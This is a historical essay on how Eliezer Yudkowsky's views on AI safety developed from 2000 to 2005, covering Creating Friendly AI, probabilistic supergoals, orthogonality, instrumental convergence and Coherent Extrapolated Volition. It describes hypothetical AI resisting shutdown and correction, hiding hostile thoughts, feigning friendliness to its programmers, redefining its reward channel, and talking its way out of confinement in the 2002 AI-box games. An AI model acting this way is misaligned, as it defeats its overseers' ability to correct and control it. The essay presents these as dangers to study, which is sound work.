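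The Wikipedia version leaves out the word "Friendly", which appears in the purpose on the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006. But organisations file that form after the end of the year it covers, so the wording probably dates from 2001 at the earliest. There is better evidence for when work on safety began. McCullagh (2001) reported in *Making HAL Your Pal*, an April article for Wired, that Yudkowsky had spent the last eight months writing about the problem, so he must have started around August 2000, within weeks of the founding. By January 2001 Yudkowsky was telling the mailing list that he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI. He had also come to accept that a friendly superintelligence could require extra effort, which he had previously denied. So the founders probably did set out simply to build a superintelligence quickly, but that was no longer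 their only purpose by the time they could accept tax-deductible donations.

### The first doubt

In his 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky explained what had started him on the problem. In 2000 he still thought he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was. It followed that nobody could have a good reason to fight over the Singularity, and he was attached to this conclusion because he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless.

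He could answer from his theory that nothing is right if life is meaningless, but he saw that this did not solve the problem. People who wanted to live whether or not life had a meaning had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would protect them. Their opposition would hinder his project now, even if life turned out to have a meaning.

Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky felt that a person who helps out of altruism should really be achieving what he thinks he is. He could not keep quiet about it, since he tried to live as if anyone might broadcast his thoughts to the world at any time, and he thought somebody might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity.

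He therefore began to work out a "fallback morality" to put into the AI in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He still had not accepted Dan Fabulich's 1999 point that goals can matter to a person without having any objective meaning. He wanted the AI to spare people in a meaningless world because they would otherwise have grounds to resist him, not because killing them would be wrong. He saw the problem as a small hole in an otherwise complete theory, and as a perfectionist he wanted to patch it. He did not yet know that the problem was hard, and knowing might have given him an excuse to drop it.

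Yudkowsky told this story eight years later as a lesson about perfectionism, so he may have tidied up the order of his thoughts. His message of January 2001 supports the main points, though. In it he wrote that extra effort "could be" necessary, and he still counted the 150,000 deaths a day among his main reasons for wanting the Singularity. He had also come to think that individuals could opt out of it, which he had denied before. He insisted that he had never seen a conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity. Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, had just described him as not caring what became of humanity once it had produced a superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 1998.

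Yudkowsky later said that at this stage he saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. Having the plan made it easier for him to doubt his old theory, because he could admit a 10% chance that it was wrong, and then 20%, without giving up on the Singularity.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute circulated a draft of the contingency plan in April 2001, released guidelines for AI developers on 14 June, and published the finished plan the next day. The guidelines recommended design features that other projects might need to adopt early to be able to add the rest later. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length explanation behind the guidelines, used "Friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, whatever its internal design, and applied the term only to AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans. The Foresight Institute carried a notice calling it the first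 specific proposal for how to design a benevolent AI. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a solution would stop working as the AI improved. He also thought a designer should prepare for an AI more powerful and harder to control than a cautious forecaster would predict, a rule he borrowed from engineering. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume light traffic, but the engineer designing the bridge should assume many heavy lorries.

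| Question | The comfortable assumption | What Yudkowsky designed for |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will it improve? | It takes months or years to pass the human level | It reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours |
| Will it need people? | It must cooperate with them to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and no need to bargain |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Someone can always pull the plug | One error that nobody can undo is too many |
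| Can people see what it is thinking? | They can know for certain that it is Friendly | It could probably hide hostile thoughts |
| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he argued that it would deserve attention even if it were unlikely. A few million lives depend on an AI that runs a city's traffic, and billions on one with nanotechnology. A 0.1% chance of the second therefore matters about as much as the certainty of the first (0.001 × 6 billion = 6 million). He did not entirely trust this kind of arithmetic, but he thought designers should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. Although the same calculation also bears on whether to hurry, he used it only to decide which AI to prepare for.

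In 2002 he tested one of his assumptions, that people could not count on keeping an AI confined. He played an AI trying to talk its way out of a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists two such games that year, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and both gatekeepers let him out. Two games between people are not much evidence about a superintelligence, but they are a reason not to be sure that a gatekeeper can simply refuse. They also lend some support to Vinge's view that a confined machine could get out, though not to his assumption that it would want to.

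### Why an AI need not be selfish

Yudkowsky thought most people decided what an AI would want by imagining a human being. *Creating Friendly AI* begins with the stories people tell about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, all of which he traced to social instincts that evolved in humans. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction, likewise asks readers to move "From Humans to 'Minds in General'".

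He held that selfishness is an evolved trait, and he used a story about a blob to explain how evolution produces behaviour that looks purposeful. The blob drifts in a primordial sea and works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. A chance mutation makes its membrane pulse, so that it swims at random into less crowded water, where it finds more food and leaves more descendants. Another mutation makes one of them change direction when the temperature rises above 83 degrees. After enough mutations like these, the blobs keep themselves close to 80 degrees, although nobody gave them that aim. Human drives arose in the same way, each because it once helped our ancestors to reproduce.

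An AI that programmers write has no such ancestors. It would put itself first only if somebody designed it to or bred it in competition with other AIs, a method that Yudkowsky thought would make Friendliness substantially harder. He applied the same argument to power. People have good reason to stop anyone from gaining too much of it, because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it. An AI without that tendency might have complete physical control of the world and never use it in a way that anyone minded.

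This is a good answer to the film plot in which the machines resent their makers and rebel, but it doesn't address an AI that harms people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. Yudkowsky knew of that danger and gave the example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computing machinery, wiping out humanity in the process. He was not very worried by it, because everyone who hears the story can tell that the AI is behaving badly, and he thought an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements could tell too. But an AI could understand that people would object and still have no reason to stop. It would also have to want what they wanted, and most of the book is about how to achieve that.

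### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky based the design on a distinction between *supergoals*, which the AI values for their own sake, and *subgoals*, which it values only because it expects them to lead to something else it values.

He illustrated this with numbers. Suppose the AI rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94. It does A, which is worth 14.81 more. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then the AI values E at

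0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

If one of the results the AI expects from A becomes less desirable, so that A's rating drops to 19, the advantage of doing A falls to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35, without anyone editing E. Subgoals depend in this way on what the AI believes. An AI that is trying to wet a sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire, but it will stop once it learns that fire doesn't. Its supergoals need not change when its beliefs do. Yudkowsky blamed much of the bad speculation about AI on people who confused subgoals with supergoals.

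In Yudkowsky's new design, the programmers have to give the AI a supergoal that needs no further justification, and the AI's chain of reasons ends there. He had previously relied on the AI to find a goal that justified itself.

Under this design, the AI would also place no value on itself and would want to survive only to serve its supergoals. But an AI can achieve very few goals once it is switched off, so almost any supergoal would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Later writers called this pattern instrumental convergence and made it central to the case that AI is dangerous.

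### Goals that the AI expects to be wrong

The programmers had to supply the supergoals, and Yudkowsky considered it nearly certain that they would get them wrong. He divided the work into three problems. *Content* is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is making it able to learn what Friendliness is, and *structure* is making it want to learn. He thought people spent far too much time arguing about content. If the AI could learn and wanted to, it could repair the programmers' mistakes.

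He proposed to do this with what he called probabilistic supergoals. The AI would treat the goal in its code as a good guess at what the programmers were trying to describe, and would treat what they told it later as further evidence.

For example, suppose programmers tell an AI traffic controller to minimise accidents but forget to add that people must be able to get where they are going. Under the written instruction, stopping all traffic scores 10 and running it carefully scores 9. Under what the programmers meant, stopping all traffic scores 0 and running it carefully still scores 9. An AI that is certain the written instruction is correct stops the traffic. It also has a reason to prevent the programmers from changing the instruction, because the change would lead to more accidents. An AI that allows a 20% chance that they meant something else gives stopping a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2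 × 0 = 8, which is less than 9, so it keeps the traffic running. It also has a reason to listen when the programmers object to something it does, because their objections help it learn its real goal.

Yudkowsky hoped that with an excellent design the programmers might not need a formal theory of right and wrong. They could answer the AI's questions about particular cases, even from gut instinct, and the AI would generalise from their answers and ask for their reasons. Ideally the AI would do the right thing even if every programmer had got it wrong. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would redesign itself accordingly.

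All of this depends on the AI having the right idea of what counts as evidence. An AI that took its goal to be whatever the programmers say would have a reason to make them say something easy to achieve. A mistake about evidence is more serious than a mistake in content, because the AI would use the faulty standard to judge every later correction. Yudkowsky admitted that the learning could go wrong in several obvious ways unless the AI started with strong ideas about what to absorb. He also thought that acquisition was probably harder than structure, but he expected anyone able to build a dangerous AI to have already solved the general problem of learning. A general ability to learn would let the AI work out what people mean, but the programmers would still have to instruct it to use that knowledge as a goal.

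### Why it would keep its goals

A seed AI that can rewrite all its code can rewrite its goals too. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected any goal without good reasons behind it to disappear eventually. By 2001 he needed the programmers' chosen goals to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence and philosophy.

Yudkowsky used the distinction between supergoals and subgoals to argue that an AI's goals could survive its changes to itself. The AI judges a change to itself as it judges any other action, by predicting the results and rating them by its current goals. A version that had stopped caring about people would do less for them, so an AI that cares about people has a reason not to make that change. In his reply to McCullagh's article, Yudkowsky offered a sentence that he thought would have intrigued readers: "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

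He assumed that the AI would understand its own goal system and be able to change any part of it, so an alteration would survive later rounds of self-improvement only if the AI's beliefs about its goals changed as well. He therefore concluded that programmers should not alter the goals without the AI's knowledge. He also wanted Friendliness to withstand programming errors and stray radiation flipping bits in the computer's memory.

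An AI that is certain of a slightly mistaken goal has the same reason to resist correction as a Friendly AI has to resist corruption. The design is therefore safe only if the AI keeps, through every rewrite, the goal of finding out what is Friendly and doing it, and the programmers' first definition of Friendliness remains open to change.

### What the AI would do with its power

Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's goals would follow what he called "volition-based Friendliness". The AI should not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent these where it finds them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. This left many moral questions to the individual. For example, death would be wrong only for someone who did not want to die.

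Yudkowsky still expected the first self-improving AI to gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. It might then act as the operating system for all the matter in human space, which he called the Sysop Scenario. Killing or harming someone without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and people could otherwise do as they liked. He now planned for a machine that let nobody die against their will, but a small private team would still build it, and the rest of the world would have no vote.

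Yudkowsky eventually disowned his writing from this period, including all of *Creating Friendly AI*. He told visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. He did not say there which of the paper's technical ideas were good or bad, but he did specifically reject the moral theory that Friendly AI was meant to be a fallback for, so it could no longer serve that purpose. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he valued the effort more than his reasons for making it, because it had forced him for the first time to think technically about how to put a morality into an AI, and he improved with practice.

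### The forecast for 2008

Yudkowsky's new concern for safety did not make him want to slow down. In the January 2001 message announcing his change of mind about Friendly AI, he also moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, welcomed the earlier date but did not believe it. He expected that, without a breakthrough in hardware, the computers of 2008 would be too crude to match the fine detail of a brain, even with every machine on the planet linked together.

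Yudkowsky answered that the range still went up to 2020, and gave four reasons for the new date:

1. He used to imagine the whole human race combining its computers to build the seed AI. Now he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, which is a cluster of ordinary computers.
2. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them working at once to do what a fast chip can do one step at a time. This cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000.
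3. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
4. He had stopped joking about whether he would ever collect a pension and started asking when he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

The fourth reason has no bearing on when the Singularity will happen. The second is a real argument, though it assumes that the brain works in parallel mostly to make up for slow parts. Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked Yudkowsky where he had written any of this up, and where the plans for staff and funding were. He replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. He said the institute would first obtain tax-exempt status, then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, then find the money and the engineers. He told Atkins to send the argument about neurons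 to a journal herself if she thought that was a good idea, and said he was not going to make a career of it.

The institute made a similar forecast in public. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes its 2001 prediction that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel counts this as a clear failure and as a sign that Yudkowsky tended to overrate his own insights. In the original passage, the institute called the date only a guess that depended heavily on funding. But it also assumed that its design would work if funded, and Yudkowsky had no working program to support that assumption.

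### Wired and the missing code

Readers of Wired noticed the lack of a program too. McCullagh's article appeared on 19 April 2001, the day after the institute released its draft, and introduced Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old with "an undeniably unusual pursuit". Yudkowsky liked the title and the summary, but complained to McCullagh that the article had too much about him and too little about the ideas. He wanted it to at least mention probabilistic supergoals, so that readers who knew cognitive science might want to read more. He also wished he had told McCullagh that any fool can design a system "that will work right if nothing goes wrong", which was why the draft was 740 kilobytes long.

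The article quoted an anonymous critic who called the whole thing worthless speculation and said, "Call me when you have running code." When Yudkowsky complained to the Extropians that he now faced disbelief from the outside world as well as from them, Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, sided with the critic. Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help write part of the project and been told to wait, did too.

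Yudkowsky told McCullagh in exasperation that the institute said everywhere that it had no code and begged people for the money to start writing some. In the meantime, he said, it was doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. He evidently regarded safety as useful work for a project that could not yet afford programmers, and he did not suggest that the institute should settle the safety questions before it started writing code. He also expected the government to interfere and spoil things. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) and a plus sign beside selective support.

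### Flare

But safety work was already delaying the code. Flare, the programming language meant to be the first stage of the old plan, was still part of the plan after the strategy changed. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told Tymes and the others that nobody could start on it until the institute had a full-time person to run the project, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI. Five days later he admitted that he had no complete description of the language to show them, but said he would happily answer questions about Friendly AI, which he had written up.

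The institute launched Flare on 23 July 2001, five weeks after it published *Creating Friendly AI*, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of development. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an old Wikipedia article, describes Flare as an "annotative" language that borrowed features from Python, Java, Lisp and several others, with the needs of a seed AI in mind. The project's foreword, "Earth Needs Flare", promised solutions in Flare to problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel also cites this promise as overconfident.

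Yudkowsky kept working on the theory of the AI itself. In April 2002 he announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a fuller account of how to build a mind. Later that year the institute added an introduction called "Why Work Toward the Singularity" to its website. By the time the institute cancelled Flare in 2003, it was giving more of its attention to Friendly AI.

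## 2002–2004: why Yudkowsky stopped trying to build

In the spring of 2002 Yudkowsky still pictured a Friendly AI as something like a person. Goertzel had argued on SL4 that nobody could predict from first principles whether an AI's goals would stay stable, any more than they could predict the weather in detail. "This is an intelligent being we're talking about, capable of making choices," Yudkowsky replied in May. He agreed that designers would have to understand what produces intelligence rather than assume it. But he thought the builders would have botched the job if someone looking at the finished AI saw only a system following its dynamics, not a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself. In June Leitl told him that any seed AI that took off would be a disaster by default, and Yudkowsky objected to the word "defaulted".

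Two years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky warned that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" produced by an AI that someone had trained to make people smile. In 2008, he explained what had changed in between in a series of essays about his own mistakes. One of them, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and realised what they would have done.

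### Three processes that steer the future

Yudkowsky spent much of 2002 studying how evolution produced human intelligence. His paper on the subject, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), divides a mind into five levels, from code up through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that he then saw natural selection and intelligence as opposites. Natural selection is blind and has to try everything out in the real world, while an intelligent mind can look ahead and test ideas in simulation.

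He had drawn much the same contrast at the time. In *Patterns and intelligence*, an April 2002 message to Goertzel, he called evolution "generic" because anyone can apply it to any problem, though it usually solves only a few special cases and uses vast amounts of computation. He called human intelligence "general" because it makes a wide range of problems easier. His example was Garry Kasparov, who roughly matched the chess computer Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second, compared with the computer's two billion.

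A reader of the paper, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's AI looked much like his idea of a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" might be possible in theory, but that human engineers could not build something they could not understand. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, and wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

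Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story that he never finished. In the story, a device forces a chosen outcome through a physical effect that reaches back in time. If C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. The device has no thoughts and did not evolve, yet it brings about whatever outcome someone has set.

Yudkowsky asked what human intelligence, natural selection and the device had in common. He answered that each squeezes the future "into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an *optimization process*. Suppose a million outcomes are about equally likely when nothing interferes, and some process reliably produces one of a particular ten. It has narrowed the future by a factor of 100,000. That figure measures how strongly the process steers the future, whether the ten outcomes are good or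 bad.

### Why a wiser mind need not choose better goals

Yudkowsky had earlier trusted superintelligence because he thought a mind able to question its goals would find the right one. The argument sounds natural because, as he explained in 2008, people who hear the word "goal" imagine somebody who wants something. They can agree that intelligence means achieving goals, and then still talk about the wisdom to judge between goals, or about an AI realising that its goals are not what the programmers meant. Neither idea makes sense for the device in the story, which cannot decide that C was a petty thing to bring about.

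An AI does differ from the device, because it has a model of the world and can include its own goals in that model. Yudkowsky's description of an AI therefore had a few more parts. Information comes in through the senses and instructions go out to whatever the AI controls. In between are a model that predicts the outcome of each possible action and a utility function that rates the outcomes. In the standard notation, the AI picks the action *a* with the highest value of

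expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, U(*o*) is the rating of that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. A more intelligent AI has more accurate probabilities and searches through more actions. Neither improvement affects U. The ratings are not predictions, so no discovery about the world can prove them wrong.

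The AI can still ask whether it should have different goals, but as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, it would judge the change by its current ones. Suppose an AI that rates outcomes by the number of paperclips they contain studies human ethics until it understands the subject better than any philosopher. It predicts that it will make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a million if it adopts human values. It also predicts, correctly, that keeping its goal will horrify everyone. It keeps the goal anyway, because that produces more paperclips and the horror doesn't affect its rating.

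By this reasoning, a designer could give the machine any utility function and get an optimizer that steers the future towards whatever that function rates highest. Philosophers later named this claim orthogonality. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who argued with the institute for years, reached a similar conclusion. His *SIAI critique* records that when somebody defended the institute's guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, he replied that values can only come from other values.

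The argument shows that a very intelligent mind with a worthless goal is possible, but not that people would build one. A commenter called Roko pressed this point under the 2008 essay. He said that his own mind was not an optimization process of this kind and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. He thought it dangerous to commit to building one merely because it was simple to describe. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, answered that one can always find a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that switches forever between two states is maximising the amount of switching. Roko replied that if whole histories count as outcomes, every agent is trivially a maximiser. Yudkowsky maintained that "the insight is the insight", though he agreed that humans do not maximise expected utility.

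Roko was right about the formula's scope. People's beliefs and desires are entangled, and people sometimes come to want different things as they learn more. A machine might be built the same way. But this does not rescue Yudkowsky's old argument, which required every sufficiently intelligent mind to shift towards what is right. If an AI's goals shift as it learns, the direction depends on how its designers built it.

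### What the 1997 design would have done

Yudkowsky then applied the new description to his own early design, in which an AI with no goals of its own would try to discover which goals were worth having. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

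He didn't explain how he got from the general idea to this result, and one commenter complained about it. The steps follow fairly directly from the design, though:

1. The AI assumes that some goal is valuable and tries to find out which. Thinking takes computers and energy, so it makes more of both.
2. Until it knows the answer, it does best to turn matter into things that would be useful for almost any goal. Suppose it considers 100 possible goals equally likely. If it devotes a tonne of metal to one of them, it has a 1% chance of having chosen well. If it makes the metal into a computer, it can use that computer later for whichever goal turns out to be right. Waiting is better as long as the AI thinks it has more than a 1% chance of finding the answer, supposing there is one.
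3. There is no goal that justifies itself to every possible mind, so the search never ends.
4. A long failure ought to make the AI suspect that no goal is valuable. But by the design's own arithmetic, that possibility never affects what it does.
5. Humans are made of matter too, and the AI has no goal yet that gives it a reason to spare them.

The fifth step is the least secure. An AI that does not know what is valuable has some reason to keep anything it could not replace, in case it turns out to be valuable. It might therefore leave people alone, or it might store a detailed record of them and use their atoms anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the design would "definitely" have killed everyone, but he also doubted that it was coherent enough to discuss, so it is safer to conclude only that nothing in the design protected people.

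The 1997 design is an extreme example of instrumental convergence, which applies to gathering resources as well as to avoiding shutdown. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win a war will both look for money and allies. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather energy, matter and computing power. Most AIs would eventually use these resources for something, but the 1997 design had nothing to use them for, so it would have kept collecting them indefinitely.

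An exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016) includes a short later statement of the idea. An AI that maximises paperclips does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms, and leaving them alive means making fewer paperclips. It would also try to improve itself, gain control of resources and, until it was nearly certain of winning, persuade its programmers that it was friendly.

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together reversed Yudkowsky's idea of the default outcome. He had thought the main danger came from people meddling with an AI's goals. Now it seemed that nearly every goal an AI might have, whether or not a programmer gave it, would lead the AI to take what people need to live. This conclusion also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to gain more by taking things than by trading for them, and that more resources would always help it serve its goal a little better.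 Yudkowsky had assumed the first since at least 2000.

### The decision to halt

Trying out one's best guess is a bad plan if nearly all designs are fatal. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

He gave two reasons why he had not said so in 2001, when he first took safety seriously. The lesser one was status. People in the field respect those who have code, and give some credit to those who would write it if they had the money, but someone who intends to build a general AI and admits to not knowing how has no recognised place at conferences. The main reason was that he had not felt that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He grew up believing that technology was good and thought of the future as indestructible. He believed that nanotechnology might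 kill everyone first, but that if humanity survived until the Singularity, the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong.

Yudkowsky had written careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a basic mistake. He now saw that such arguments had no effect on the outcome, just as a landmine goes off however good someone's reasons are for stepping there. He concluded that the only rule that could have saved him while he was still ignorant was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

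The obvious objection to stopping is that other people may build a superintelligence anyway. Yudkowsky had once used that argument himself, and his reply in 2008 was mostly about the psychology of the people who make it. He thought AI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them but could not really imagine killing six billion people by mistake. That may be true, but it doesn't help a cautious researcher decide what to do about a reckless one. He also wrote that he was not "being graded on a curve", meaning the best project in the world could still kill everyone. This is a better answer, though it works only under certain conditions.

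A simple model makes the conditions clear. Suppose that a team can go ahead now and be sure of finishing first, with a chance *s* that its AI turns out well. Or it can wait until it has a sound theory, which would raise its chance to *t*. While it waits, there is a chance *w* that a rival finishes first, and the rival's AI turns out well with a chance *r*. Then the chance of a good outcome is

going now: *s*

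waiting: *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *t*.

Suppose the rival is reckless and will probably win, so that *w* is 90%, *r* is 1% and *t* is 50%. Waiting then gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If the team's own chance without the theory is only 1%, it should wait, even though it will probably lose the race, but if its chance is 30%, it should go now. The rule about safe ground is therefore good advice for a team whose unproven design is almost certain to fail, but bad advice for one with a decent but unproven design and much worse competitors.

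Yudkowsky believed he was in the first position, because the designs that turn out well are a tiny fraction of all possible designs. When he tried to explain this to other would-be builders, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. A commenter on the essay concluded that beating a rival in a race matters only to someone who can offer a better outcome than the rival's. Legg, by contrast, thought that a project that solved safety first would probably not be the first to build anything.

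Yudkowsky had little hope of slowing down the others in the race or of finding another route. On 9 December 2002, in a message that another commenter quoted, he said he would like to see research organisations work on raising human intelligence. He offered them all his ideas if somebody would pay at least $100 million a year and sort out the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. But he thought humanity was not attentive enough for that to happen, and meanwhile computers kept getting faster. In May 2003 he challenged Hibbard, who wanted the government to regulate AI, to name a single enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. He said nobody had yet met this challenge. Hibbard answered that he was arguing from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation and did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it. He later drafted a regulation.

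Yudkowsky now saw himself as racing to finish his theory before other people had enough computing power to build an AI without it. In a message to Hibbard earlier that month, he argued that a large enough computer might let people produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, but that no amount of computing power would make it Friendly. He knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He still meant to build an AI once he knew how. *Update to Friendly AI theory*, a notice he posted with the Foresight Institute in June 2004, described what the AI was supposed to do "if the Singularity Institute can get it running". He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the whole human species was happy for him to go ahead.

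### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The notice announced an essay called "Collective Volition", now known as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humans would want. He no longer expected it to discover a goal valid for every mind.

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a decision from what he called a *volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B and gives him box A has not really helped him.

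The essay extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would go about it roughly like this:

1. Build a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as the later steps need.
2. Predict how that person's choices would change with more knowledge, more time to think and more contact with other people. Someone who wants to commit a murder, but also wishes to be free of hatred, would probably turn against the murder.
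3. Keep track of how reliable the predictions are. Yudkowsky called unpredictability *spread*, self-contradiction *muddle*, and the difficulty of explaining the result to the present person *distance*.
4. Look for strong agreement among the results. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
5. Act where people agree, and leave the choice open where they do not.

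He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Within two days he decided that several of these rules were guesses about what would make a pleasant world and did not belong in the starting procedure. He left both versions in the essay. He called the procedure an *initial dynamic* because he expected the AI to use it first to find out whether people would prefer a different one. They might choose another kind of AI, a constitution, or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut down.

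A few days later Yudkowsky had to explain on SL4 why the AI should not simply try to satisfy people's wishes. An AI with that aim could alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its decisions as an attempt to approximate what humanity would decide.

He preferred this to a list of moral principles because he thought any list would leave too much out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers managed to copy ten of them into an AI, it would ignore the rest and might keep everyone safe at the cost of their liberty. He also did not trust himself to choose the list. To guard against his own errors, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what rules he would want them to follow. He would not want them to build their present beliefs into an AI, so by the same reasoning he should not build in his own.

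In both the proposal and the plan he had abandoned, programmers who do not know what is right leave the question to a machine that can think better than they can. The 1997 machine would have looked for an answer that did not depend on human nature, whereas the 2004 machine would look for one in human brains, where Dan Fabulich had located value in 1999. If there were a moral argument that nobody could resist, the AI would find it by predicting that people would accept it.

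Yudkowsky discussed several ways his proposal could go badly. In one, only 20% of people would become kinder with more knowledge and thought, and the other 80% would vote to allow the torture of newly created minds. He admitted that this was "a real possibility". He would not add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted result and could only approve it or switch the AI off. If the first attempt failed, the programmers might try another starting definition, up to three in all, because if they could keep trying until the result looked right, they would be choosing it themselves.

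The starting definition is itself a problem because someone has to decide exactly what "knew more" or "grown up farther together" means, and different definitions might lead humanity to different futures. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The staff of a small nonprofit would make that decision. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal improved on the institute's earlier guidelines, which had left words like "good" and "mistaken" undefined, but complained that it still took too little account of politics before the Singularity.

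### Choosing a goal and keeping it

The essay is about what an AI should aim at, which Yudkowsky insisted was separate from the technical question of how to keep any aim intact while the AI rewrites itself. He compared the first to explaining why one wants to fly to London and the second to explaining a Boeing 747. People enjoyed arguing about the aim so much that he feared they would do nothing else, so he announced a charge for speculating on SL4 about what the AI would decide, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

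He actually listed three problems, because an aim has to get from the programmer's head into the machine:

| Problem | How hard Yudkowsky thought it was in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Keep a well-specified aim unchanged while the AI modifies itself | Relatively straightforward in theory |
| Choose something good for the AI to do | In the middle |
| Find a way of specifying aims that does not automatically wipe out humanity | The hard part |

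The smiley faces come from the third problem. The programmers want people to be happy, so they train the AI to make humans smile. The AI learns a goal that tiny pictures of smiles satisfy just as well, so it covers the Solar System with them. This can happen even if the programmers mean well and the AI's goal stays stable, because the goal it learned isn't the one they intended.

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 message to SL4, Yudkowsky described what a solution to the stability problem would look like. The designers would state a property of the AI mathematically, and the AI would prove that every new version of itself kept that property. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, to show that a proof would not be enough. Someone might prove that a self-improving version of AIXI would always maximise its reward channel, but the AI might then redefine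 the channel as a counter inside itself and increase the number. The theorem would still be true, "but you would have proved something unhelpful".

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole process that created it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He was still working out how to do this. He hoped for near certainty about the code, but suggested "say, 90% probability" that the code would match the programmers' intentions, which is well short of knowing that the AI is safe. With six billion lives at stake, a 10% chance of a fatal mismatch would mean an expected 600 million deaths, even if everything else worked.

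### How reliable is the 2008 account?

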